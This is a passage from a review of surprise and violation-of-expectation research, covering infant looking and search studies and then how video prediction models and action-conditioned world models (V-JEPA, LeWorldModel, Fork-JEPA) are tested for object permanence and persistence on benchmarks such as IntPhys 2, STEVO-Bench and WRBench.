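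### An explanation after the event

*Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) raises the possibility that infants who bang the toy may only want to make the event happen again, rather than find its cause. Imitation doesn't fit the solidity result well, because infants who had seen the wall stop the toy had at least as much reason to imitate a collision, yet they leaned less towards banging. It fits the support result better, since only the infants in the impossible version had seen the toy go over an edge.

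Perez and Feigenson were more concerned with arousal. An impossible event might make infants more active, and an active infant might go on handling whichever toy is familiar. To test this, they kept the impossible event the same but added an explanation afterwards. If infants explored because they were aroused, they should explore as much as before, but if they were looking for a cause, they should stop once they had one.

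Infants about 11 months old watched a truck or a ball roll behind a screen towards a red wall. After the screen was removed, the experimenter turned the wall to show its face. Some infants saw that the wall was solid, and others saw an opening large enough for the toy to pass through. Each infant then had 30 seconds with the toy and a new object.

| What the infant saw | Infants | Extra time exploring the toy rather than the new object |
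|---|---|---|
| Solid wall, toy on the near side | 22 | 0.09 s |
| Solid wall, toy on the far side | 24 | 3.76 s |
| Wall with an opening, toy on the far side | 20 | −1.62 s |
| The same, repeated with new infants | 20 | −0.12 s |

The explanation removed the preference for the toy. The difference from the infants who saw the toy beyond a solid wall was significant in the first group of 20 (P = 0.02) and borderline in the second (P = 0.05). Both comparisons use the same 24 solid-wall infants, so if they happened to score unusually high, both results would look stronger than they should.

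Across the two groups who saw the opening, infants who looked at it longer later spent more of their time on the new object. Looking time at the solid wall did not predict how infants later spent their time. Perez and Feigenson infer that long looks at the opening reflected deeper processing, which reduced surprise. So within a few minutes, infants probably looked longer at one event because it surprised them and at another because they were resolving their surprise. Only their later play helps to tell these two reasons apart.

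This experiment rules out the simple arousal account, but a wall with a hole in it is odd and may have made infants forget the event. Perez and Feigenson answer that infants looked at both kinds of wall for about the same time. They also propose a better control, turning the wall upside down so that the opening is at the top. The wall would then be just as odd but would not explain the event. A 2016 study by Wang and Goldman, which they discuss, also gives some reason for caution. In that study, 12-month-olds used information to revise their expectations when it came before a surprising event, but not when it came after.

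If impossible events arouse infants, their pupils should widen. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports a preregistered study that measured pupil size in 21 infants aged 9 to 10 months during surprise tests from four areas of knowledge. It found no clear general effect. This is some evidence against the arousal account, and it doesn't confirm what looking times suggest, but a sample of 21 could easily miss a modest effect.

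### Older children

The link between surprise and learning also appears in older children. Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, tested children aged three to six in a science museum, 38 of them in the first experiment. An experimenter showed children an event that ended either normally or in a seemingly impossible way, such as an object changing places through hidden trapdoors, and then taught them an invented verb once. Children learned the verb only after the seemingly impossible ending. A later experiment found that surprise improved learning only about the object that had behaved unexpectedly. Cao, Smith-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Violations of social expectations enhance infants' learning*, found that surprising social behaviour also improves infants' learning.

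Feigenson is a co-author of all these learning studies, so results from other researchers are especially important. Perez and Feigenson describe a 2017 experiment by Sim and Xu, in which an experimenter drew, apparently at random, from two boxes of balls in many colours. Infants of 13 months spent more time reaching into the box that had yielded balls of a single colour, an outcome that was improbable but not impossible. Perez and Feigenson also replicated the preference for the toy from the impossible event, but they used only the solidity event, so they could not replicate the contrast between banging and dropping.

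A 2012 study by Bonawitz and colleagues, which Stahl and Feigenson describe in their 2017 paper, has the most persuasive design. The researchers sorted children aged five to seven by their theory of balance. Some thought that an object balances at its geometric centre, others at its centre of mass. Each child then saw an object balance in a way that fitted or broke their theory, and could choose between that object and a new toy. Children whose theory had failed went back to the balancing object, and the others took the new toy. The display's appearance cannot explain the choice, because the same balancing point can confirm one theory and refute the other. Children whose theory had failed were also more likely to suggest a hidden cause, such as a magnet.

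### The A-not-B error

When an infant does nothing, the evidence is much harder to interpret. The best-known case is an error that Piaget discovered. An experimenter hides a toy at one place, A, and the infant finds it there, usually several times. The experimenter then hides the toy at B while the infant watches, and the infant still reaches for A.

Infants usually make the error only if there is a short wait between hiding and reaching. Diamond (1988), in *Abilities and neural mechanisms*, reports that this wait is two to five seconds for infants of about seven and a half to nine months. After ten seconds they reach at random, even when the toy is at A. Marcovitch and Zelazo (1999), in *The A-Not-B Error*, pooled 107 experimental conditions and found that performance depended on age, the delay and the number of earlier trials at A.

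Infants' looking suggests more knowledge than their reaching does. Ahmed and Ruffman (1998), in *Why do infants make A not B errors in a search task*, hid a toy at A, moved it to B and, after a delay, retrieved it from one of the two places. Infants of 8 to 12 months looked longer when the toy came out of A. They did so even after delays at which they searched in the wrong place themselves, and after delays of 15 seconds. Their looking reflected the toy's move, a kind of updating that the drawbridge experiment could not test.

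Diamond attributes the error to a combination of weak memory and difficulty suppressing a practised response. The memory of the latest hiding place fades within seconds, while the rewarded habit of reaching to A lasts much longer. In *Understanding the A-not-B Error* (Diamond, 1998), she reports that infants who made the error stopped making it when she shortened the delay by two or three seconds, and made it again when she restored the delay, which is good evidence for the role of memory. As evidence that infants also struggle to suppress the habit, she points out that some reach to A even when the covers are transparent and the toy is in plain view at B.

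Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, doubt that inhibition explains the error. Infants make it even if they have only watched the toy at A and never reached for it. In a version with a third location and a visible toy, infants who chose wrongly picked the third location as often as A, as if at random. Munakata and colleagues propose instead that knowledge of a hidden object comes in degrees. In their computer model, the activity that represents an object continues after the object disappears, and this activity grows stronger with experience. Weak activity may be enough to register a mismatch but not to guide a reach.

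They also trained seven-month-olds to retrieve toys and found that the infants retrieved visible toys more often than hidden ones, even when both called for the same actions. A lack of skill at moving obstacles therefore can't fully explain why infants fail to retrieve hidden toys. In Spelke and von Hofsten's *Predictive Reaching for Occluded Objects by 6-Month-Old Infants* (2001), infants reached far less for a moving object when a screen hid part of its path, although the screen was out of reach and did not obstruct their reaching. Both results favour the view that infants' representations of objects vary in strength over the view that infants only have trouble planning. They do not rule out poor inhibition as one cause of the A-not-B error, and Diamond thinks the theories overlap a good deal.

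### Recognising and predicting

The gap may also arise because an infant must work out where the toy is before seeing it to reach correctly, but need only recognise that the revealed scene is wrong to look longer. Diamond compares this with a 1974 experiment in which newborns heard a tone before receiving glucose. Their heart rate did not change in anticipation of the glucose, but it slowed on the rare trials when the glucose did not come.

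The same gap exists in much older children. Four-month-olds pass a looking test of the principle that a solid surface stops a falling object, but many two-year-olds do not apply it when they reach for a hidden ball. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, let two-year-olds watch a ball fall to the floor of a small stage three times. The experimenter then added a shelf, put one cup on it and one below, hid everything behind a screen and dropped the ball again. Only 12 of 30 children reached for the upper cup, although 25 of 30 other children chose that cup when they had no clue to the ball's position. Among children aged about two and a half, 14 of 15 chose the upper cup after seeing the same events.

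Hood and colleagues suggest that two-year-olds can use the rule of solidity to judge a finished event but not yet to predict one. If so, infants in surprise tests may not be predicting anything. They may note the arrangement and check the outcome against it once the screen is gone. Researchers often credit infants with more than this, but even this requires them to remember the shelf and have some understanding that objects can't pass through it.

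Meltzoff and Moore (1998) point out that there is no puzzle if infants' looking doesn't reflect knowledge. They also complain that defenders of early knowledge have no good explanation of why infants can't act on it. Research on memory strength and prediction has suggested explanations, but none is generally accepted. For now, we cannot conclude from an infant's failure to search that the infant lacks the belief.

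### Diagnostic actions

A diagnostic action is one that makes sense only if the observer had a particular expectation and saw it violated. Suppose that 30% of observers with the expectation perform the action after a violation, and 5% of those without it do so anyway. If an observer was equally likely to have the expectation or not, seeing the action raises the probability that they had it to 0.86, while not seeing the action lowers it only to 0.42. Not seeing the action is much weaker evidence than seeing it, because most observers with the expectation don't perform it either.

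A comparable measure for any acting system therefore needs an action that is rare without the violation and specific to it. Suppose a software agent saved a report and later finds an older version in its place. The agent might list the folder again after almost any odd result, but it would have little reason to compare the file's modification time with the time of its own save unless it expected to find its version there. A different violation, such as a change in who may open the file, should prompt a different check, just as infants responded differently to objects that hovered and objects that passed through a wall. An explanation, such as a note that a colleague restored the old version, should make the check less frequent.

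The experimenter also needs to know that the agent can perform the action and has a reason to. Otherwise, an agent that carries on after seeing something unexpected is as hard to interpret as the infant who reaches for A.

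## Video models and surprise at impossible events

Psychologists have to infer an infant's surprise from how long it looks, and Paulus considers this inference weak. Researchers can measure surprise directly in a neural network that predicts video. The network predicts the rest of a clip from its first frames, and the researchers calculate how far the prediction is from the actual frames. They still have to infer a specific piece of knowledge from the surprise, and Paulus doubts that inference too.

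### Surprise as prediction error

Most recent studies compare representations instead of pixels. A representation is the list of numbers into which a network converts a stretch of video. In the method of Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, an encoder f represents the context frames, a predictor p uses this to predict the representation of the coming frames, and a second encoder g represents the frames that actually arrive:

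surprise = ‖ p(f(context frames)) − g(coming frames) ‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The researchers repeat this calculation along the video, then take the average or the maximum of the results.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen drops. In the possible video the ball is there, and in the impossible one it has vanished. The videos are identical until the screen drops, so the model makes the same prediction for both, say (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). Surprise is the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and the representation of the outcome. If the possible outcome is represented as (0.7, 0.3, 0.5), the surprise is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. If the impossible outcome is represented as (0.1, 0.3, 0.9), it is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.2. If two earlier measurements were 0.3 and 0.4 in both videos, the average surprise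 is 0.30 for the possible video and 0.63 for the impossible one. The model gets the pair right because the impossible video has the higher average. Guessing would get half of all pairs right.

The comparison depends only on which video in a pair produces more surprise, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. The differences were tiny in Garrido and colleagues' tests of object permanence. Average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, and within a pair, the impossible video's surprise was higher by 0.008 on average. Surprise varied more than this between scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016, because some scenes are harder to predict. Matching the videos removes this variation, which would otherwise make the effect hard to see.

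### Early tests

The first systems of this kind had a concept of an object built in. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) describes ADEPT, a 2019 system by Smith and colleagues that combined coarse object representations with probabilistic reasoning about physics. Its developers compared its surprise with people's judgments of the same events. Such a system can show that assuming that objects persist would produce the right reactions, but not that a network can learn this assumption from video.

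IntPhys, a benchmark that Riochet and colleagues introduced in 2018, allowed researchers to test any video model. It groups its videos in fours, as does its successor, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). In one *IntPhys 2* scene, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick. In each case, one video shows the ball rolling straight on and another shows it changing course. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course is possible only when the brick is there. A model whose error is always higher for the change of course therefore gets the clear-path pair right and the blocked-path pair wrong, for a score of 50%. The drawbridge experiment needed a separate control group to account for infants' preference for one movement over another.

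X-VoE (Dai et al., 2023) added tests of whether a model can explain an outcome by inferring events it did not see. Baillargeon used a second rabbit to test the same ability in infants.

### V-JEPA

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, has no built-in concept of an object. It learns by predicting the representation of large hidden blocks of a video from the visible parts. The target representations come from a second encoder, which is a slowly updated average of the encoder being trained. Because the network predicts representations rather than pixels, it can ignore details that no one could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves. The main model learned from about two million videos of human activities, hand movements and tutorials. It was not trained on the benchmarks or to tell possible events from impossible ones.

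Garrido and colleagues tested the model on matched pairs from three benchmarks. It got 98% right on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (a larger simulated set) and 62% on InfLevel-lab (filmed scenes). To see which concepts it had learned, they trained five smaller versions on tutorial videos alone and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The untrained networks show how much accidental differences between the videos can raise a score.

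| Benchmark | Concept | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity of motion | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Constant shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity of motion | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
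| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA did not do significantly better than the untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab failures can be explained by limited memory, because the clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom comes too early for V-JEPA to retain it. Limited memory doesn't explain the failure on solidity in GRASP, so these results are not good evidence that V-JEPA learned solidity, the principle on which the drawbridge experiment depends.

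The researchers also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only marginally better than untrained networks. The language models had a different task, which was to say which video was impossible. A model might have relevant information and still answer badly, but Qwen2-VL usually gave each answer a probability close to one half, so its answers probably weren't masking a clear preference. Gemini failed to choose a video about 10 to 15% of the time, which counted as an error.

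Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting representations is the key to V-JEPA's success. Their experiments with different training setups partly support this. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered accuracy on IntPhys by only about 5 points. A model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%, and one trained on just 128 hours of different videos scored over 70% on every concept. The type of video mattered more, since a model trained only on short clips of hand movements scored near chance. But Bordes and colleagues later found that Cosmos-4B, which they class as a pixel-predicting model, scored 85% on IntPhys, so predicting learned representations is not the only way to do well on this test.

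On a private set of IntPhys videos, the main V-JEPA model made errors on fewer than 0.3% of pairs, compared with 12.5% to 30% for people recruited online. The model did much worse when it judged videos singly, where the error rate is the chance that a random possible video ranks as more surprising than a random impossible one. This rate was 37% to 39%, depending on the concept, when videos were ranked by average surprise. Ranking them by maximum surprise lowered it to between 19% and 30%, somewhat better than people's 24% to 38%. The rate rose to between 28% and 44% when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

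In the main comparisons, the researchers often chose the amount of context that gave the best score for each concept, so these results show what a model can do under favourable settings. V-JEPA's performance was only slightly lower when every test used the same setting, with two frames of context and the next 14 to predict. Garrido and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to predict where a visible ball will be later than to remember the ball once it is hidden. If so, V-JEPA can do well on object permanence by making its prediction while the object is still in view, which takes a real expectation about the world but no persistent record of the hidden object.

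### IntPhys 2

IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of view. It tests object permanence, constant properties, continuity and solidity. The answers for 344 of the videos are private, and Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* provides the only way to score a model on them. Bordes and colleagues report these results:

| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, private answers |
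|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The table makes the models look better than they are. Each main-set score is the best of several runs with different settings. The video predictors also only had to compare the two videos in a pair, whereas people judged each video separately. On the private set, V-JEPA 2's score amounts to 97 correct pairs out of 172, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

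Bordes and colleagues suspect that the longer gaps exceed what the models can remember. This is plausible, but the scenes are also more complex than before, and the test doesn't vary gap length and complexity separately. Camera movement can't be the whole explanation, because the models did poorly with fixed cameras too.

Later results have not improved much. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three young children. It scored 50%, and the three models they compared it with scored 52% to 54%. One of the three, V-JEPA 2, scored 52%, well below the 57.5% in the table, so the choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In the pairs Su and colleagues examined, surprise rose and fell almost identically in the possible and impossible videos,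 so small amounts of noise determined the answer.

PhiZero, a world model from July 2026, converts each video into a sequence of symbols for the changes it shows. It then picks the video with the more probable sequence. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 56.3%, slightly below V-JEPA 2's best a year earlier. The language model scores in the table are from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer open models, including Qwen3-VL, and argues that such models tend to call events plausible because nearly all their training videos show possible events.

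*The Flip Test* (2026) evaluates 11 video generators, including some of the newest. Each model gets two nearly identical starting images that should lead to opposite outcomes, and generates a video from each. It must get both right, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. No model exceeded 5.3% on simulated scenes, and the best on real scenes, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, reached 31.3%. The scores on simulated scenes are far below chance, which suggests that the models often generate the same outcome for both images, so that one is always wrong. They may have learned what usually happens in such a scene without accounting for the detail that should change it.

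### Measuring surprise at the violation

Averaging the error over a whole video can reward a model for reacting to something other than the violation. Suppose the model divides a frame into ten patches, and the ball should be in one of them. In the impossible video, the error is 0.3 lower in that patch and 0.05 higher in each of the other nine. The total error is therefore 9 × 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.15 higher in the impossible video, so the model gets the pair right, even though the ball's disappearance made its patch easier to predict. The error in the other patches may differ because of shadows or compression. It may also differ in patches that look the same in both videos, because V-JEPA's representation of each patch depends on the rest of the clip.

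Xu and Cai therefore measured the error only where and when the violation is visible. For each pair of videos, they found the first frame in which the relevant object differs, marked the area of difference from then on, and compared errors only in patches that overlap this area. They tested four V-JEPA models on IntPhys and on Physical Concepts, a set of simulated scenes. Two of the models were trained on video from cameras worn on children's heads.

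They give the most detailed results for an early version of one of these child-video models, tested on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts. Both measures were correct on 47 pairs and both were wrong on 60. Only the localized measure was correct on 24, and only the whole-video measure was correct on 19. The usual method, which uses the whole-video measure, would therefore count 66 pairs as successes, but in 19 of them the impossible video's error was not higher where the violation occurred. In one of those 19, its error was higher by 0.0007 overall but lower by 0.03 at the violation.

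This model was right on fewer than half the pairs by either measure, so much of the disagreement may be noise. The other child-video model provides clearer evidence. Its score on continuity fell from about 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai localized the error, so most of its apparent knowledge of continuity came from elsewhere in the video. A larger V-JEPA model's score on the same concept rose from about 68% to 73%, which suggests that averaging over the whole video had hidden a real reaction.

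Agreement between the two measures is not by itself evidence of understanding. In the early model's training run, they agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% after 12,000 steps and 89% at the end, when accuracy on Physical Concepts was still near 50%. The error difference at the violation grew during training, but only among pairs that both measures got right.

Knowing where the error occurs also doesn't explain why it is high or low. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a lower error for the impossible video exactly where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suggest this happened because the object was moving in the possible video but missing from the impossible one, and an empty background is easier to predict than a moving object. They have not tested this explanation.

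### Motion or possibility

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, ran an experiment that separates the effect of how an object moves from the effect of whether that movement is physically possible. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. They rendered 256 versions of the scene and measured V-JEPA 2's prediction error over the frames that followed.

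The average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The impossible event's error was 0.0069 higher than the possible event's over the gap, but 0.0067 lower on the platform. A test that used only the gap would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 understands support. One possible reason is that the model predicts that a falling ball will keep falling, regardless of what is below it. But the researchers did not establish the cause, and they tested only one type of scene.

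They also found that a smaller V-JEPA 2 model often had a higher error for a single repeated frame than for the original moving video. This is harder to interpret, because a frozen picture of a falling object is physically odd too. The effect of colour is simpler to interpret, because shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error on average without changing the physics. As with the perceptual confounds in infant studies, a measured reaction can have several causes at once.

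V-JEPA 2's representations may contain information about impossible events that its prediction error does not reflect. Hristov and colleagues trained a probe on the model's representations of IntPhys 2 videos, and the probe distinguished possible from impossible events in new scenes 58% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports 55% to 68% for similar probes on a range of video models. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78% for V-JEPA 2 with a more powerful probe, and accuracy 24 points lower when the frames were out of order. Because these probes learn from labelled examples of impossible events, they may pick up information that the model does not use in its own predictions.

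Matched videos rule out several simple explanations for a high score. Unusual textures or a crowded scene can't explain it, because they appear in both videos. A complete set of four videos also rules out a general preference for one movement. V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys is therefore good evidence that its predictions reflected how the objects' movements fitted the scene. It is weaker evidence that the model learned a general principle such as "objects persist", since scores fell to near chance when the scenes were more realistic and the gaps longer. The model may have learned narrower regularities that hold in simple scenes over a second or two.

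### From watching to acting

An acting system has a single stream of events, with no matched video for comparison, and must decide whether its error is high enough to need attention. Hristov and colleagues tested this by choosing a threshold on 24 versions of their falling-ball scene and applying it to the other 256. The threshold wrongly flagged 69% of the possible events and missed 23% of the impossible ones. Since impossible events are very rare outside a laboratory, a robot that stopped to investigate every alarm would spend nearly all its investigation time on ordinary events.

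Researchers calculate V-JEPA's prediction error outside the model, and the model does not use it to plan. Infants who look longer when a toy appears in the wrong place often still search in the wrong place, so even a reliable error signal would not show that a system can use that signal to choose an action.

An acting system also causes many of the changes it sees, so it has to distinguish a cup moved by its own arm from one moved by something else. V-JEPA can't take actions into account, and Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that it predicts only as an observer. Like Su and colleagues, they suggest that a model may need data about actions to learn how objects interact. Some newer models take actions as input. Hristov and colleagues gave three of them the wrong action while leaving the video unchanged, and the error rose in all three, so these models use the action in their predictions.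 The teleportation tests in *LeWorldModel* use a model of this type.

The most important difference is that video benchmarks mostly test rules that hold everywhere, such as the rule that balls don't vanish, while an agent also needs expectations about its particular surroundings, like the cook's expectations about the knife drawer. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, so it cannot keep such expectations for long.

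## Objects moved, recoloured or changed out of view

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts what will happen next if an agent takes a particular action. Unlike V-JEPA, it takes the action as an input, so it can in principle distinguish a cube that the robot's arm pushed from one that moved by itself. A planner can also use it to compare the predicted results of many plans before carrying one out.

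### Predicting and planning in LeWorldModel

*LeWorldModel*, from March 2026, trains a two-part network with about 15 million parameters. An encoder turns each frame into a list of 192 numbers, z. A predictor takes the latest lists and the next action, and outputs ẑ, its prediction of the next frame's list. Both parts learn together from recorded episodes, without rewards or task descriptions. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same list, so the training also pushes the lists to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

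To plan, the system encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal. It samples 300 sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead after H steps, and scores them:

cost = ‖ ẑ(after H steps) − z(goal) ‖²

The planner keeps the 30 best-scoring sequences, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats this 10 to 30 times. It then carries out the best plan and starts again from the resulting frame. On a block-pushing task, this succeeded in 96% of attempts, averaged over three training runs.

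The surprise test uses prediction error and involves no planning. The V-JEPA tests also use prediction error, but in this test the prediction depends on the action.

### The jump and the colour change

The researchers ran the test in three simulated environments. In TwoRoom, a dot seen from above travels through a door from one room to another. In PushT, a dot pushes a T-shaped block. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down elsewhere. Each episode had an undisturbed version, one with a colour change partway through, and one with a jump to a random position. The colour change is the essential control because it indicates how much of the reaction to the jump comes from the changed picture alone.

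LeWorldModel's error rose significantly after the jump in all three environments (p < 0.01). It rose less after the colour change, and not significantly. The researchers also tested PLDM, which likewise learns its encoder and predictor together, and DINO-WM, which adds a predictor to an image encoder already trained on a far larger and more varied set of images. In TwoRoom and PushT, both models' errors rose after the colour change as well as the jump. With the cube, PLDM's error rose less and not always significantly, and DINO-WM's did not rise significantly after either change. DINO-WM still planned slightly better than LeWorldModel in that environment, so a simulator that reacts weakly to a teleported cube can still be useful for moving cubes.

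*LeWorldModel* concludes that the network is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones, but the reported statistics don't establish this. The reaction to the jump was significant and the reaction to the colour change was not. Showing that the two reactions differ requires comparing them directly, because the reaction to the colour change may have just missed the threshold for significance.

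### Fork-JEPA and the size of the difference

*Two Actions from One State*, from November 2026, provides the figures for such a comparison and introduces a model called Fork-JEPA. Recorded episodes show only one action from each state, so a simulator can predict them well without learning what a different action would have done. The researchers therefore returned the environment to a saved state, took two different actions from it, and trained the model to predict the difference between the outcomes. They also trained it to reconstruct the earlier state from the later one. Fork-JEPA uses the same planner and main network as LeWorldModel.

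The surprise test used 100 events per task, matched so that every version began with the same frames and actions. The table gives the mean prediction error at the moment of the change. Each model's errors are on a different scale, so only the ratios are comparable between models.

| Environment | Model | Undisturbed | Colour change | Jump | Jump ÷ colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 0.069 | 1.553 | 2.064 | 1.3 |
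| TwoRoom | Fork-JEPA | 0.007 | 0.428 | 3.196 | 7.5 |
| PushT | LeWorldModel | 0.010 | 0.772 | 1.940 | 2.5 |
| PushT | Fork-JEPA | 0.009 | 0.582 | 1.999 | 3.4 |
| OGBench-Cube | LeWorldModel | 0.004 | 0.598 | 1.124 | 1.9 |
| OGBench-Cube | Fork-JEPA | 0.003 | 0.289 | 0.869 | 3.0 |

In TwoRoom, the colour change alone multiplied LeWorldModel's error by about 23, and the jump multiplied it by about 30. This is hard to reconcile with the March paper's interpretation, at least in that environment, because the colour change raised the error most of the way to the jump's level without any impossible motion. The jump still raised the error more than the colour change did in all three environments. Differences in setup may partly explain the discrepancy, since the March version of LeWorldModel predicted from a single frame in TwoRoom and the November version from three.

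A ratio above 1 is also too easy a standard. Recolouring an object changes the pixels it covers, while moving it changes those pixels and about as many again in the new place. A system that counted changed pixels would therefore have a ratio of about 2. This is only a rough guide, because these models compare learned representations, but LeWorldModel's ratios of 1.3, 2.5 and 1.9 are not clearly above 2. The PushT ratios are especially uncertain because the objects moved and recoloured were not the same. The November study moved the object under the agent's control but recoloured the goal region, and the March study moved both the dot and the block but recoloured only the block.

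Fork-JEPA's ratios are high enough to need another explanation. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned what actions can do also registers what they cannot do. A simpler explanation is that the new training favours information that actions affect. Actions change an object's position but never its colour, so the encoder may represent colour less strongly. A stricter control would compare two movements of equal length, only one of which the action could have caused. This would rule out both colour and the amount of change in the picture as explanations.

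Even a perfect result on that control would be weak evidence about persistence. Nothing in these environments goes out of view for long, and the jump happens between consecutive observations. In TwoRoom, LeWorldModel could detect the jump from only the previous frame and the action. The error then falls again as frames with the object in its new place fill the predictor's short history. An agent more often has to handle a change that happened while it was looking elsewhere, such as an edit to a record it had already read.

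### Processes that continue behind a screen

To test persistence, an experimenter has to hide the object while it changes. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, did this with video generators in their benchmark, STEVO-Bench. Its 225 tasks cover six kinds of change, including gradual processes such as pouring water, simple motion such as a falling ball, and the expected behaviour of people and animals. Each task gives the model a starting image and instructions for an action that starts the process. For ordinary video generators, a sheet of cardboard or a curtain then temporarily covers the scene, or the lights go out for a time. For models that accept camera commands, the camera turns away and back.

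These models have to generate the outcome, whereas an infant or V-JEPA only has to react to one, so STEVO-Bench is closer to a search test than to a surprise test. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each video with separate yes-or-no questions. They first excluded videos in which the process never started or the view was never properly blocked. A remaining video counted as a success if the process had progressed while hidden, nothing physically impossible had happened, and the scene was otherwise unchanged.

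| Model | Process moved on | Scene coherent | Physically plausible | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 66.5% | 82.6% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 8.1% |
| WAN 2.2 | 7.7% | 58.4% | 52.0% | 0.9% |
| Genie 3 (camera commands) | 2.9% | 27.3% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| HY-WorldPlay (camera commands) | 0.0% | 88.2% | 72.2% | 0.0% |

High scores for plausibility and coherence don't make up for a lack of progress, because a model can get both by freezing the scene. A scene in which nothing happens contains no impossible events. HY-WorldPlay appears to freeze scenes in this way. In one example from *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, the blog post about the benchmark, the camera turns away while a cup is filling, and the cup is empty when the camera turns back. When Genie 3 and another model, Lingbot, did continue a process, they often failed to turn the camera as commanded.

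The most informative comparison is between hidden processes and the same kinds of process in full view. For Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the share of videos in which the process advanced fell from 84.6% in full view to 17.4% when hidden, and success fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. The 12.4% figure cannot be the average of the two models' success rates in the table, so the exact size of the drop in success is uncertain, but it is large on either figure. Errors by Gemini, which judged the videos, are unlikely to explain these results. Gemini agreed with human annotators on whether the process had advanced in 79.5% of cases, and the annotators agreed with each other in 74.7%. Judgments this noisy can't reliably rank two models a few points apart, but the noise is too small to explain a fall from 84.6% to 17.4%.

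Remembering earlier frames doesn't solve the problem. Ma and colleagues tested VMem, a model that stores views of a scene and retrieves them later. When the camera returned to a ball that should have rolled down a slope, VMem reproduced the opening frame almost exactly, with the ball still at the top. It kept a record of the hidden object, which is the part of persistence that the drawbridge experiment tested, but didn't update that record.

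### Scoring only the objects that return

A video generator can avoid the test by always keeping the object in the picture. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench, a benchmark designed to address this problem. In one task, a cat on a bedroom floor jumps onto the bed while the camera turns away, and should be on the bed when the camera turns back. The benchmark has 25 scenes, each with four types of event: an object moves to another place, changes its condition (for example by folding or tipping over), does both, or does neither. The camera either stays still or turns in one of two directions.

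The researchers generated 9,600 videos with 23 models. They scored an object's state only in the 2,073 videos where it was hidden and then came back in recognisable form. If it never came back, they recorded no result instead of a failure. This is the right choice, for the same reason that an infant's failure to search doesn't prove ignorance, but it leaves some models with very few scored videos.

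A second model, Qwen-3.5-9B, answers questions about whether the video shows the expected outcome, and the score is the average probability it gives to the favourable answers. The score is therefore not a success rate. If the model gave favourable and unfavourable answers equal probability on every question, the score would be 0.5.

| Model | Videos with a usable return | State score while in view | State score after return |
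|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| LiveWorld | 39.6% | 0.541 | 0.600 |
| HyDRA | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Lingbot World Act | 6.4% | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| Kling v2.6 | 3.3% | 0.674 | 0.617 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that current models generate the world like a tracking shot, and that an object that leaves the view returns in the state in which it was last seen. The models that were best at bringing objects back were not much better than the others at showing them in the right state. LiveWorld has a component for simulating what happens off screen, but it sometimes brought back two copies of the subject.

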